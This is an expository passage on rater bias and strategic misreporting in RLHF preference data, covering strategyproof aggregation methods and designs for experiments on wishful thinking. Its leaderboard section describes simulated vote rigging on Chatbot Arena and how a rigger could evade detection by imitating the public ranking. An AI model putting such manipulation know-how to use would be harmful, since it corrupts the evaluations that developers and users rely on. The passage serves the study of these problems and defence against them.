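To account for people's existing beliefs, Tappin and colleagues asked 501 American adults how likely each of 16 political statements was to be true. Half the statements favoured one party and half the other. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew to be correct two times in three, and later they judged the statements again. The researchers could then compute what each person should have concluded. For example, someone who began at 60% and saw TRUE should have moved to 75%. In this study and a second one, people who did better on a test of analytic thinking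 ended closer to the correct figure, and there was little evidence that they leaned further towards their own party. This is evidence against the idea that the cleverest partisans are the most biased, but it does not show that partisans are unbiased.

Tappin and colleagues also point out that rating evidence harshly is different from refusing to learn from it. In Kunda's 1987 study, the women who doubted the caffeine article still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

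### How far anyone can tell the two apart

The political scientist Andrew Little argues that the difficulty goes beyond poor designs. In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (2021), he analyses a model in which people want to be accurate but also want to reach a particular conclusion. He shows that every such person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", someone who has different starting beliefs and no preferred conclusion, but who would hold the same beliefs as that person after seeing any evidence.

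For example, a man with no feelings about his story might think it 50% likely to be good, but his wish for it to be good raises this to 80%. If he then treats all new evidence correctly, he will respond to every review exactly as a disinterested person who started at 80% would. Comparing their responses therefore cannot show which of them has the wish.

This result also limits the defence of interested raters. Little points out that a Bayesian explanation of how someone's beliefs changed is not meaningful evidence that their wishes played no part. The worked example shows that a stake effect can arise without desire, but it can't establish whether desire was absent in any particular case.

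Researchers can still detect a wish if it changes how people treat later information. Someone who reasons correctly reaches the same final belief regardless of the order in which two facts arrive. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used this principle to design a test with real state ballot propositions that had supporters in both parties.

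In the first experiment, 1,500 American partisans considered six propositions, each presented with endorsements from politicians and a reason to vote for or against it. Participants showed many of the usual signs of bias. They rated a reason about 10 points more persuasive, on a 100-point scale, when it matched the opinion they already held. Endorsement by their own party rather than the other one raised their support by about 12 percentage points, roughly twice the effect of reading a favourable reason rather than an unfavourable one. If loyalty had distorted how people read the reasons, the endorsements should have had more effect when people saw them first, but the order made no detectable difference.

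The second experiment replaced the endorsements with a writing task. Another 1,500 people had to argue for or against each of three propositions, with sides assigned at random and a possible bonus for being persuasive. Among people who learned their side after reading the information, those assigned to argue in favour ended up 7.1 points more supportive than those assigned to argue against. The difference was 4.7 points larger among people who learned their side beforehand. The lawsuit experiment by Babcock and colleagues had found the same pattern.

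Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may activate motivated reasoning more than party loyalty does. A contractor who quietly compares two answers is more like the participants in the first experiment, while a user who rates an assistant's reply after spending ten messages defending her business plan to it is more like those in the second. But the propositions in the first experiment had no strong connection to either party, so we can infer little from the result about how people would rate an answer on abortion or one about their own work.

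The order test also cannot detect whether a wish shaped someone's beliefs before the experiment began, which Little and Nunnari describe as nearly impossible to detect with any design. They consider this influence less harmful in the long run, because people who treat new evidence correctly should eventually converge. But a rater who judges one reply about his story and moves on may never see enough evidence to do so.

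### Expectations about AI systems

Ratings of AI systems also change with what people expect of them. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 participants one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each participant first saw a page describing a model from the same family. The page described the assigned model accurately for a third of participants, a more capable model for another third, and a less capable one for the rest. Participants then used their model to recreate an image, write a message applying for a job and make up funny acronyms. Everyone could win the same $10 bonuses for the best work, so no group had more reason than another to want its model to do well.

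Before using the model, people who had read the inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 for people who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed as people used the model, but some of it remained after all three tasks. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and the description had no significant effect.

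Participants rated their overall impression of a model, not individual answers, so the effect on a choice between two replies could differ. Another model, GPT-5, graded the work, and its grades agreed only modestly with human raters' grades, although the humans agreed no better with one another. The researchers also did not correct for the number of tests they ran. On the acronym task, people who expected a weak model wrote longer messages and submitted work that borrowed less of the model's wording, so some of the difference between the two groups' impressions may reflect how they had worked with the model.

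Dandekar and colleagues found a related effect on preferences of the kind used in RLHF. They showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then chose between a faster and a more cautious clip in 15 pairs, all showing legal driving. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = .015). Neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no video, and the analysis included only choices that people said they were extremely confident in.

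These experiments support the claim that beliefs can change ratings even when the rater has no stake in the result, but they give less support to the claim that interested raters know more. People who read an inflated description had worse information than those who read an accurate one, but the description still changed their ratings. An employee who has heard for months that her company's new model is excellent might overrate it for the same reason, even if she doesn't care whether it succeeds.

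### Questions with a checkable answer

The case for interested raters is weakest when they can check the answer. Suppose both raters in the worked example look up the claim and find it is true. A reliable source would certainly have asserted it, and an unreliable one would have done so half the time, so both raters should now think there is a 67% chance that the source is reliable, whatever they believed about the claim before. If the claim turns out to be false, both should conclude that the source is unreliable. Different beliefs about the claim cannot explain any remaining gap between the raters, though different expectations of the source still could, unless an experiment equalises those beforehand.

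Little and Nunnari cite Exley and Kessler (2024), who found that people make basic mistakes in addition when the wrong total lets them believe something more pleasant. Taste and private knowledge don't explain these errors, since the correct total is the same for everyone and finding it takes no inside information.

Many replies address several kinds of question at once. An answer about a woman's business plan may include a figure for her rent, a forecast of her sales and some encouragement. She is the best judge of whether the encouragement helps her, and she may know things about her customers that justify an unusual view of the forecast. But if she looks up the rent, finds the figure is right and still marks the reply down as inaccurate, her circumstances and tastes can't justify the rating.

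An error made in good faith also affects training. Suppose a claim is true, but a rater thinks it is only 30% likely and does not check. She will reasonably prefer a reply that denies the claim to one that asserts it. The reward model then learns to score the false reply higher, just as it would if she had wanted the claim to be false. A psychologist may only need to know whether the rater reasoned well, but a developer also needs to know whether the rater's initial belief was correct.

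## The view that interested raters misreport on purpose

On this view, the main danger from raters with a stake is that they deliberately misreport which output is better. For example, staff who want their company's assistant to keep people talking may choose a reply that invites another message, even though they know a shorter one would serve the user better. They judge the replies correctly, so better information would not change what they choose.

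One reason to fear lying more than self-deception is that a liar doesn't have to justify her ratings to herself. In Kunda's account, people can deceive themselves only if they find a justification that would satisfy an outsider, which limits how far their judgements can shift. A liar can choose the worse answer every time, or save her false ratings for the comparisons that matter most to her. Hiring more capable raters doesn't help, because a rater who sees quality clearly can also see which false rating would be most useful.

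*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review of research on collective decisions and machine learning, treats annotators as strategic once they understand how a developer combines their ratings. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give two examples of misreporting in other fields. Some weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain to gain influence over a platform's combined forecast, and some workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, falsely claim experience or equipment to get better-paid work. Neither example involves a false rating of an AI output. The research on misreporting in RLHF is mostly proofs and simulations, which show what a dishonest rater could achieve but not how many raters are dishonest.

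Many raters also have little reason to lie. The man with the short story cannot improve the reply he already has by pressing thumbs-up, and one rating among millions will hardly affect later replies. Misreporting makes more sense for people who supply many ratings and care about the model's long-term behaviour, such as employees or an organised group of users. It is also easier when nobody else rates the same outputs, as was usual for InstructGPT.

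### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Suppose a developer asks five raters how blunt an assistant should be about people's writing, from 0 (all praise) to 100 (all criticism), and sets the model to the average answer. The raters want 20, 30, 40, 50 and 70, and each is happier the closer the model comes to their own number. If they all report honestly, the model ends up at 42. But the rater who wants 70 can report 100, which raises the average to 48. The rater who wants 20 can then report 0, which lowers it to 44.

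If all five raters keep adjusting, the reports can settle at 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100. The average is then 40, and no rater can gain by changing their own report. The developer sees two extreme groups, although three of the five wanted something between 30 and 50.

Suppose the developer instead uses the median, the middle answer. With honest reports, the median is 40. If the rater who wants 70 reports 100, the median is still 40. She can move it only by reporting a number below 40, which takes the model further from what she wants. The same reasoning applies to the other raters, so none of them can gain by lying.

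A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting, whatever the other raters report. The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median has this property when each person has one favourite point and likes results less the further they are from it. Under the same condition, a group of raters cannot all gain by lying together. But a majority with a shared stake doesn't need to lie, because if three of the five raters want 90 and say so, the median is 90.

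In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024), Hao and Duan describe simple averaging of raters' feedback as current practice. Fitting a reward model to comparisons does something close to averaging too. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues cite a proof that fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to many people's choices amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate points for every rival ranked below it. A voter can help her favourite in a Borda count by ranking its strongest rival last, even if she thinks that rival is second best.

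### What one strategic rater can do in RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, each of $k$ raters compares $n$ pairs of outputs that the developer chose in advance. Every output has a set of measurable features, such as detail or warmth. Each rater gives each feature a weight, positive if she wants more of it and negative if she wants less. Her reward from an output is the sum of its features, each multiplied by her weight for it. When she compares two outputs, the Bradley-Terry formula uses their rewards to give the probability that she chooses each one.

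A strategic rater invents false weights and answers every comparison as if they were hers. She cares only about how much reward the trained model gives her under her true weights. The developer wants the model that gives the raters the highest average reward. Strategyproofness then means that, for every rater $i$ and whatever data the others supply,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\text{model trained on her honest answers})\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[J_i(\text{model trained on her false answers})\right],$$

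where $J_i$ is her true reward from the model and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the randomness in the answers.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for combining people's preferences fail this test. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, is designed to select the model with the highest total reward. In their example, with concrete labels added here, the first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. The developer can train a model in style A, with 0.5 units each of detail and warmth, or in style B, with 0.75 units of detail and no warmth.

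| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total if both are honest** | **1.0** | **0.75** |
| First rater's reward if she pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| **Total with her false report** | **0.5** | **0.75** |

Honest reports lead to style A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, she gets style B, and her true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75. She can also manipulate the other method, MaxMin-RLHF, which looks for the model that is best for the worst-off rater, by pretending that style A would give her no reward.

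The damage can be much greater. Suppose ten of eleven raters care only about accuracy, each giving it a weight of 1, and the eleventh cares only about some quirk of style. The developer can train one of two models. The first is accurate. The second has no accuracy, a trace of the quirk and a great deal of a feature nobody cares about, such as a particular layout. The eleventh rater claims to care about layout with a weight of 10, the most the method allows. Her claim narrowly outweighs the other ten raters' honest answers, so the developer trains the second model. If the trace of the quirk is worth 0.01 to her, total reward falls from about 10 to 0.01.

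Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole achievable reward, even with unlimited data. This worst case requires one rater who can claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. She can do that by choosing very consistently, because consistent choices imply a large difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry formula.

### The limit on strategyproof methods

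Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method (one under which raters cannot gain by misreporting) can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average reward, where $k$ is the number of raters. With 40 raters, about the number who worked on InstructGPT, the guarantee is at most 2.5%. Collecting more comparisons does not raise this limit, and adding raters lowers it.

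The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. Under the theorem, if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and nobody can ever gain by voting dishonestly, the rule must always pick the same voter's favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a strategyproof training method with a better guarantee could be turned into a voting rule that the theorem rules out. Following one rater can leave the others much worse off. Suppose one of 40 raters likes model A best and model B almost as much, while the other 39 love B and get nothing from A. A rule that follows her picks A, which benefits only her, although B would have benefited all 40.

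The five raters choosing a level of bluntness escaped this limit because their options lay along a single line. To extend that idea to many features, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), then works as follows:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, from her own comparisons.
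2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, allowing for every combination of values within the margins.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If the developer knew every rater's reported weights exactly, this method would be fully strategyproof. The best model would have as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of each with a negative one. If the median weight on warmth is positive, a rater who wants more warmth already gets as much as possible. If it is negative, exaggerating her own positive weight doesn't change the median.

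In practice the developer has to estimate the weights, and errors in the estimates can leave a small reward for lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the gain is at most proportional to

$$\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when the rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the models the developer could train. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per rater roughly halves this limit.

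They guarantee that the trained model's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about $\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n}$, leaving out smaller factors, where $k$ is the number of raters and $n$ is the number of comparisons from each. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second, so a developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term the same.

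These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The developer must know which features matter, and each rater's preference must be a simple weighted sum of them. The features must also be able to vary independently, which is doubtful for written answers, since a more detailed answer has more room for mistakes. The raters must represent the people the model will serve, and each rater must make many comparisons, whereas an ordinary user may leave only a few thumbs-ups. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test the algorithm on real raters or a language model.

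The proof also treats the median weight as close to the average when there are many raters. That is reasonable if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters mildly dislike a feature, with a weight of −1, and 40% strongly like it, with a weight of 5. The average weight is 1.4 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. Using the median would remove a feature that does more good than harm, because the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel.

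### Payments and track records

Some researchers use payments to discourage misreporting. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024), each group supplies a whole reward model, and the developer combines them. The researchers fine-tuned a version of Llama 2, an openly available language model, with one reward model for harmlessness and another for humour. They found that a group could benefit from misreporting its preferences, but that their payment rule made honest reporting the best strategy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this approach as VCG-style, after a family of schemes that typically charge each participant for the loss its report imposes on the others. Such a scheme could suit companies that commission a model together, but charging individual users for a thumbs-up seems impractical.

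Hao and Duan's 2026 method needs no payments, but it does need an answer that the developer can check later. Their example is a navigation app whose users report whether a road is congested. Road sensors later show which users were right, and the app gives those users more weight. Users who want lasting influence therefore do best by reporting what they believe. Over time, the gap between the app's average loss and the loss from relying on the most accurate user shrinks towards zero. Hao and Duan prove that this does not happen if the app uses the median of the reports, which never gives the most accurate user full weight. The method does not suit judgements such as praise of a short story, because the developer has no correct answer to check them against.

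When a developer has no answer key to check raters against, it can compare them with one another. *Peer prediction* pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) designs such payments for pairwise comparisons. The researchers assume that raters' private impressions are related in a particular way, so that one rater's impression helps predict what others will report. Under this assumption, they prove that each rater does best by answering honestly if the others do too.

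*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) extends peer prediction to full rankings and bases payments on how many pairs two raters put in the same order. In simulations, honest raters tended to earn more than raters who answered at random. The results were also favourable when the researchers used real people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and treated those rankings as honest. But these payments depend on raters wanting them, and a rater whose employer would gain a great deal from a better score has little reason to care about a small bonus. And if most raters share a stake and rate accordingly, an honest rater will agree with fewer of them and may earn less.

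*Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that most of this research assumes the raters are contracted professionals. For ordinary users, it proposes giving more weight to people whose choices seem reliable, using known differences in quality between models to judge reliability. That could catch careless raters, but a strategic rater could still seem reliable by answering honestly whenever she had nothing to gain from lying.

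### Votes on public leaderboards

The best measurements of what dishonest ratings can do come from public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley-Terry formula. A high rank brings publicity and can affect funding and revenue, so a developer's staff have a material stake in the result. The votes do not train the models directly, but reward models are fitted to human preferences with much the same arithmetic.

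*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated dishonest voting on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million real votes. It took 696 dishonest votes to move the second-placed model to first, and 3,127 to move the fifth-placed model to first. Near the bottom, where models had fewer votes, 381 dishonest votes lifted a model from 129th place to 125th. For comparison, LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) requires at least 1,000 votes before a new model appears in the ranking.

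Later simulations needed fewer votes or produced larger changes. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) improved models' positions with only hundreds of votes. Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Many models could rise two or three places with fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes (under 2% of the total). Some rose as many as 20 places with up to 10,000 dishonest votes.

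Rankings can be fragile even when everyone is honest. Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully written questions, were more robust. A dishonest voter therefore has more power when the models' scores are close, whatever the method of counting.

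All these experiments used copies of the data, so they measure how vulnerable a ranking is, not how often people cheat. The platform's operators said in 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records no removal of manipulated votes between April and October. It does record corrections for two voting biases in May 2026, one of them a preference for the answer on the left. Neither source rules out undetected or unannounced cheating.

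Chatbot Arena already had protection against bots, limits on how often people could vote and checks for suspicious users. The researchers who ran the first set of simulations warned the operators in August 2024, and the site then began adding reCAPTCHA (a test to tell people from bots) and user logins. The researchers estimated that manipulation would cost about $440 without any defences. They also proposed comparing each person's votes with the usual pattern, but found that someone who imitated the public ranking could avoid detection. Publishing slightly altered scores would make imitators easier to catch but the ranking less accurate. In their view, such measures can make cheating much more expensive but can't stop someone with enough money to hire real people.

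### Raters who believe their own ratings

A strategyproof method removes the reward for misreporting one's opinion. The man who sincerely finds the praise of his story convincing is already reporting his opinion, so the method gives him no reason to change his rating. Peer prediction has the same limitation. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies it to training language models, proves that it rewards participants for reporting their beliefs "as is", so the developer still receives any beliefs that wishful thinking has distorted.

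Suppose five people with no stake in an answer would rate its quality at 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The median is 40. If a stake leads the last three to sincerely judge the answer 20 points higher, their ratings become 60, 65 and 70, and the median rises to 60. None of the five could bring the median closer to their own judgement by lying. If the stake had raised only the highest rating, the median would have stayed at 40. The median can therefore limit the influence of a biased minority, whether or not its members are sincere. This requires several raters, though, and a user who asks about their own story is usually the reply's only rater.

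In Kleine Buening and colleagues' framework, a rater is honest if she reports what she wants from the trained model, and the developer treats every such wish as legitimate. A strategyproof method would stop the restaurant owner from gaining by exaggerating her wish for customers, but it would not require her to set that wish aside.

If the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment skewed their scores to please whoever had hired them, removing any reward for doing so should close the gap between the two sides. The gap should remain if they believed their scores. Experiments that remove the motive to misreport rely on this difference. A developer needs to know whether its raters are misreporting or believe their skewed scores, because removing the reward should fix only the misreporting.

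## Experimental designs that separate desire from belief and from strategy

All three views can explain a stake effect, but they differ on when it should disappear. The table shows what each view predicts will happen to the effect if an experimenter changes one thing.

| Change | Stake distorts judgement | Raters know more or want different things | Raters misreport on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
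| Chance decides who has the stake | Remains | Disappears | Remains |
| The rating cannot affect the rater's payoff | Remains | Remains | Disappears |
| Raters earn money for accuracy | Remains, perhaps smaller | Remains if it comes from knowledge, shrinks if it comes from taste | Shrinks, and disappears if accuracy pays better than lying |
| All raters hold the same information | Remains | Disappears if it comes from knowledge, remains if it comes from taste | Remains |

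No single design change separates all three explanations. But if researchers assign stakes at random and the ratings cannot affect anyone's payoff, a stake effect is hard to explain except as motivated judgement. One exception is when raters can learn something about the case from the stake itself. For example, an expert who learns that the defence has hired her may infer that the defence has a good case, and could then give a lower risk score without wanting to please her client.

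The best experiments of this kind come from economics and psychology, and none of them used ratings of AI outputs.

### Calculating a stake effect

Suppose interested and disinterested raters score the same replies on a seven-point scale:

| | Congenial replies | Uncongenial replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested raters | 5.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Disinterested raters | 5.1 | 5.0 | 0.1 |

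The stake effect, the difference between the two differences, is (5.6 − 4.8) − (5.1 − 5.0), or 0.7.

Interested raters scored congenial replies 0.5 higher than disinterested raters did and uncongenial replies 0.2 lower, so most of the effect comes from generosity towards congenial replies. An experiment with two opposed groups and no neutral one, like Murrie and colleagues' study of forensic experts, can't separate this generosity from harshness towards uncongenial replies.

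Measuring a stake effect takes a lot of data, because the effect combines four averages, each with its own sampling error. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 and each average comes from 100 independent ratings, the standard error of the stake effect is 2 × 1.5/√100, or 0.30. An effect of 0.7 is then only a little over twice its standard error. Researchers would need about 144 independent ratings for each average to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% level. Repeated ratings from one person add less information than ratings from different people, because a lenient rater tends to be lenient every time.

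### Paying people according to a price they must predict

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) gave people a financial stake in a fact they could not influence. He showed 145 Oxford students charts of wheat prices, adapted from real stock prices, and asked them to predict the price on day 100, which was always between £4,000 and £16,000. Students playing Farmers had grown their wheat for £4,000 and would sell it at the day-100 price. Students playing Bakers would buy wheat at that price and sell their bread for £16,000. In most sessions they received £1 in real money for every £1,000 of profit, so Farmers gained from a high price and Bakers from a low one. Everyone could also earn a separate bonus for an accurate prediction.

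On average, Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than Bakers did (standard error £123). This excludes 13 students who admitted they had not always reported their best guess. Including them reduces the gap to £390. Both figures are less than 4% of the range of possible prices, so the bias was small.

Prior knowledge can't easily explain the gap, because roles were assigned at random and everyone saw the same charts. Attempts to influence the result can't easily explain it either, because predictions couldn't change the price. The students' one tactical reason to misreport was to hedge. A Farmer who wanted steadier earnings could predict a slightly lower price than she expected, making her more likely to earn the accuracy bonus when her profit was disappointing. But hedging narrows the gap between Farmers and Bakers, so it can't be the cause.

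The price of wheat also had no bearing on the students' self-image. Money alone may therefore be enough to shift a sincere judgement, which matters for contractors who rate outputs that have nothing to do with them.

Mayraz also tested whether people choose how far to deceive themselves. In one economic theory, Optimal Expectations, people weigh the pleasure of a hopeful belief against the cost of being wrong. In Mayraz's own model, desire affects judgement without any such weighing. The two models predict these gaps between Farmers and Bakers:

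$$\text{Optimal Expectations: gap} \propto \frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{Mayraz's model: gap} \propto \kappa\sigma^2.$$

Here $\kappa$ is how strongly a student's profit depends on the price, $\sigma^2$ measures the student's uncertainty about the price, and $\alpha$ is the size of the accuracy bonus. Both models predict a larger bias when people have more at stake or know less. But if the bonus is made five times as large, the gap should fall to a fifth under Optimal Expectations and stay the same under Mayraz's model.

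The gap was £298 in sessions with a maximum bonus of £1, £560 with £2 and £645 with £5. The apparent increase could be chance (p = .40), but the results were incompatible with the decrease that Optimal Expectations predicts (p = .014). In a revised version of *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2013) reanalysed the data from all 145 students, then again without four outliers, and the gap was largest with the £5 bonus in both analyses.

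The gap was £635 on the charts students felt least confident about and £269 on the others. People's wishes affect their judgements more when they are uncertain, as Kunda's account also implies.

If some students thought the task was hopeless and simply entered the price they would like, the least confident students should have been the most biased. The gap was larger among more confident students (£628) than among less confident ones (£276), although this difference could be chance (p = .07).

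Another weakness is that Mayraz assigned roles to whole sessions of 10 to 13 students. A question asked aloud might have influenced everyone in the room, and his standard errors do not account for similarities among students in the same session. With only 12 sessions, this could make the result look more certain than it is. The experiment also had no neutral group.

The finding about bonuses may not apply to every task. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues ran four experiments in which 1,116 people identified patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. People were less likely to identify those patterns correctly, especially when the evidence was ambiguous. Higher pay for accuracy reduced this bias only when accuracy depended on effort. Studying a price chart for longer may not help much, which could explain why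 Mayraz's bonuses had no clear effect. Bonuses may therefore reduce bias more when a rater can look up a date than when they have to judge a sales forecast.

### Testing whether people trust welcome messages

An experimenter can assign participants the role of Farmer but not a political party, and partisans' existing beliefs give them a legitimate reason to trust different sources. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) describes a design that removes this reason without changing anyone's politics.

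Participants first answered a factual question with a number. In one question, they read that the United States had 54 murders and manslaughters per million people in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and estimated the rate in 2016. They gave their median guess, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then read a message that the answer was greater or less than their guess. The message came at random from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants judged how likely it was that the message came from True News.

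Suppose a woman guesses 60. By her own account, there is a 50% chance that the answer is higher. True News says "greater" if the answer is higher, and Fake News says it if the answer is lower, so she should think each source equally likely to send this message. If she began by thinking the two sources equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{True News} \mid \text{“greater”}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5.$$

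The same is true if the message reads "less". Someone who guesses 45 also gets a message about their own guess, so they have no reason to trust one message more than the other either. Thaler's design tests each person on a claim they think is 50% likely, so even someone who is slow to change their mind should treat both messages alike.

Thaler ran the experiment online in 2018 with 987 Americans who had passed attention checks. The main analysis covered the 897 who preferred one of the two major parties and used nine politically charged topics, including crime, climate change and racial discrimination. On average, people thought a message was 9 percentage points more likely to be true if it favoured their party's position, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The effect was significant for eight of the nine topics. A replication a year later confirmed the main findings.

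The experiment also included neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States. People trusted messages on these topics less than messages that favoured their party, but more than messages that went against it. This suggests that they both overrated welcome messages and underrated unwelcome ones.

People also trusted Fake News more than True News on political topics. If someone's guess is already too high, a message that the answer is even higher must be false. Thaler argues that earlier wishful thinking had pushed people's guesses in the direction they favoured, so the false messages tended to be the ones people wanted to hear. A developer who trained a model on such judgements would be rewarding errors that users already held.

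This is strong evidence against the explanation that partisans simply start from different beliefs, but weaker evidence that they were sincere. Participants earned up to 100 points for each judgement, and each point raised their chance of a $10 bonus by a tenth of a percentage point. Under the scoring rule, a person who believed the chance was 5 in 10 but reported 6 in 10 lost only one point on average, so standing up for her party cost her about a cent. People may also have ignored the definitions of the two sources and judged each message as they would an ordinary headline, having learned to distrust news that favoured the other side.

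The same method could test the effect of a rater's self-image. The man with the short story could name a score that he thinks a panel of editors is equally likely to have exceeded or fallen short of. An assistant would then tell him that the panel's score was higher or lower, and he would rate how likely that reply is to be true. If he trusts "higher" more than "lower", his beliefs about the quality of the story don't explain the difference. Thaler included a similar question about how well participants had done in the experiment, and found motivated reasoning there too.

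### Lower standards or poorer detection

A rater with a stake in the result who approves too many flawed replies may be missing the errors, or she may notice as much as anyone else but demand less before approving a reply. *Signal detection theory* separates these possibilities. *Sensitivity* is how well a rater can tell good replies from bad ones, and the *threshold* is how convincing a reply has to be before she approves it.

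Both can be calculated if researchers know which replies contain errors. Let $H$ be the proportion of accurate replies that the rater accepts and $F$ the proportion of flawed replies that she accepts. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

where $d'$ is sensitivity and $c$ is the threshold. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A negative $c$ means that the rater is inclined to accept. The formulas assume that accurate and flawed replies make equally variable impressions on her.

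| Invented example | Accurate replies accepted | Flawed replies accepted | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Threshold ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested rater | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Interested rater with lower standards | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Interested rater who misses errors | 84% | 31% | 1.5 | −0.25 |

Both interested raters accept 31% of the flawed replies, about twice as many as the disinterested rater. The rater with lower standards also accepts more of the accurate replies, and her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell accurate replies from flawed ones, is unchanged. The other interested rater accepts no more of the accurate replies than the disinterested rater, so her sensitivity is lower. If people check welcome claims less carefully, as the experiments on motivated scepticism suggest, their sensitivity should be lower for welcome replies.

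A rater may have a lower threshold for several reasons. She may be approving replies she knows are wrong, or she may have found that replies of this kind are usually right and so reasonably demand less from each one. The two measures describe how her ratings differ from other people's, but researchers need to control her stake, her information and her payoff to find out why.

### Paying for one reading of an ambiguous image

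Response times can add information about how a bias enters a judgement. *Drift–diffusion modeling reveals that masked faces are preconceived as unfriendly* explains that a person who leans towards an answer beforehand and a person who takes in the evidence unevenly will both choose the favoured answer more often and more quickly. Researchers use the drift-diffusion model to try to tell these two biases apart.

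The model treats a quick decision as a build-up of noisy evidence. A running total moves up and down until it reaches one of two limits, each of which triggers a different answer. The *starting point* is where the total begins, and the *drift rate* is the average speed at which the evidence moves it towards one limit. A person who wants to see a face may start closer to the limit for "face" and so need less evidence to give that answer. Or she may start in the middle but take in evidence for a face more readily.

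Choices alone can't separate these biases. If an image is perfectly ambiguous and the total starts 55% of the way from the "scene" limit to the "face" limit, the model predicts the answer "face" 55% of the time. A small drift towards "face" from a central starting point can produce the same percentage. But the two biases affect response times differently. A biased starting point mainly affects fast answers, because noise soon outweighs it, whereas biased drift affects slow answers as well.

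Leong, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying motivated seeing*, used this model in an experiment with 30 people in a brain scanner. Each image was a blend of a face and a scene, and participants earned 10 cents for correctly saying which was stronger. Before each image, they saw a 40-cent bet on which it would be. If a teammate had made the bet, the participant won 40 cents when it was correct and lost 40 cents when it was wrong. If an opponent had made it, the payoffs were reversed. The actual image settled the bet, whatever the participant reported seeing.

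People tended to report the category that would win them money. Being reminded of the word "face" or "scene" by the bet doesn't explain this, because they became less likely to report a scene when an opponent bet on "scene". They had nothing to gain from a false report, and people with a stronger bias earned less overall. According to Leong and colleagues, worse perception of the images did not explain the lower earnings. A separate group of 28 people showed the same pattern outside the scanner.

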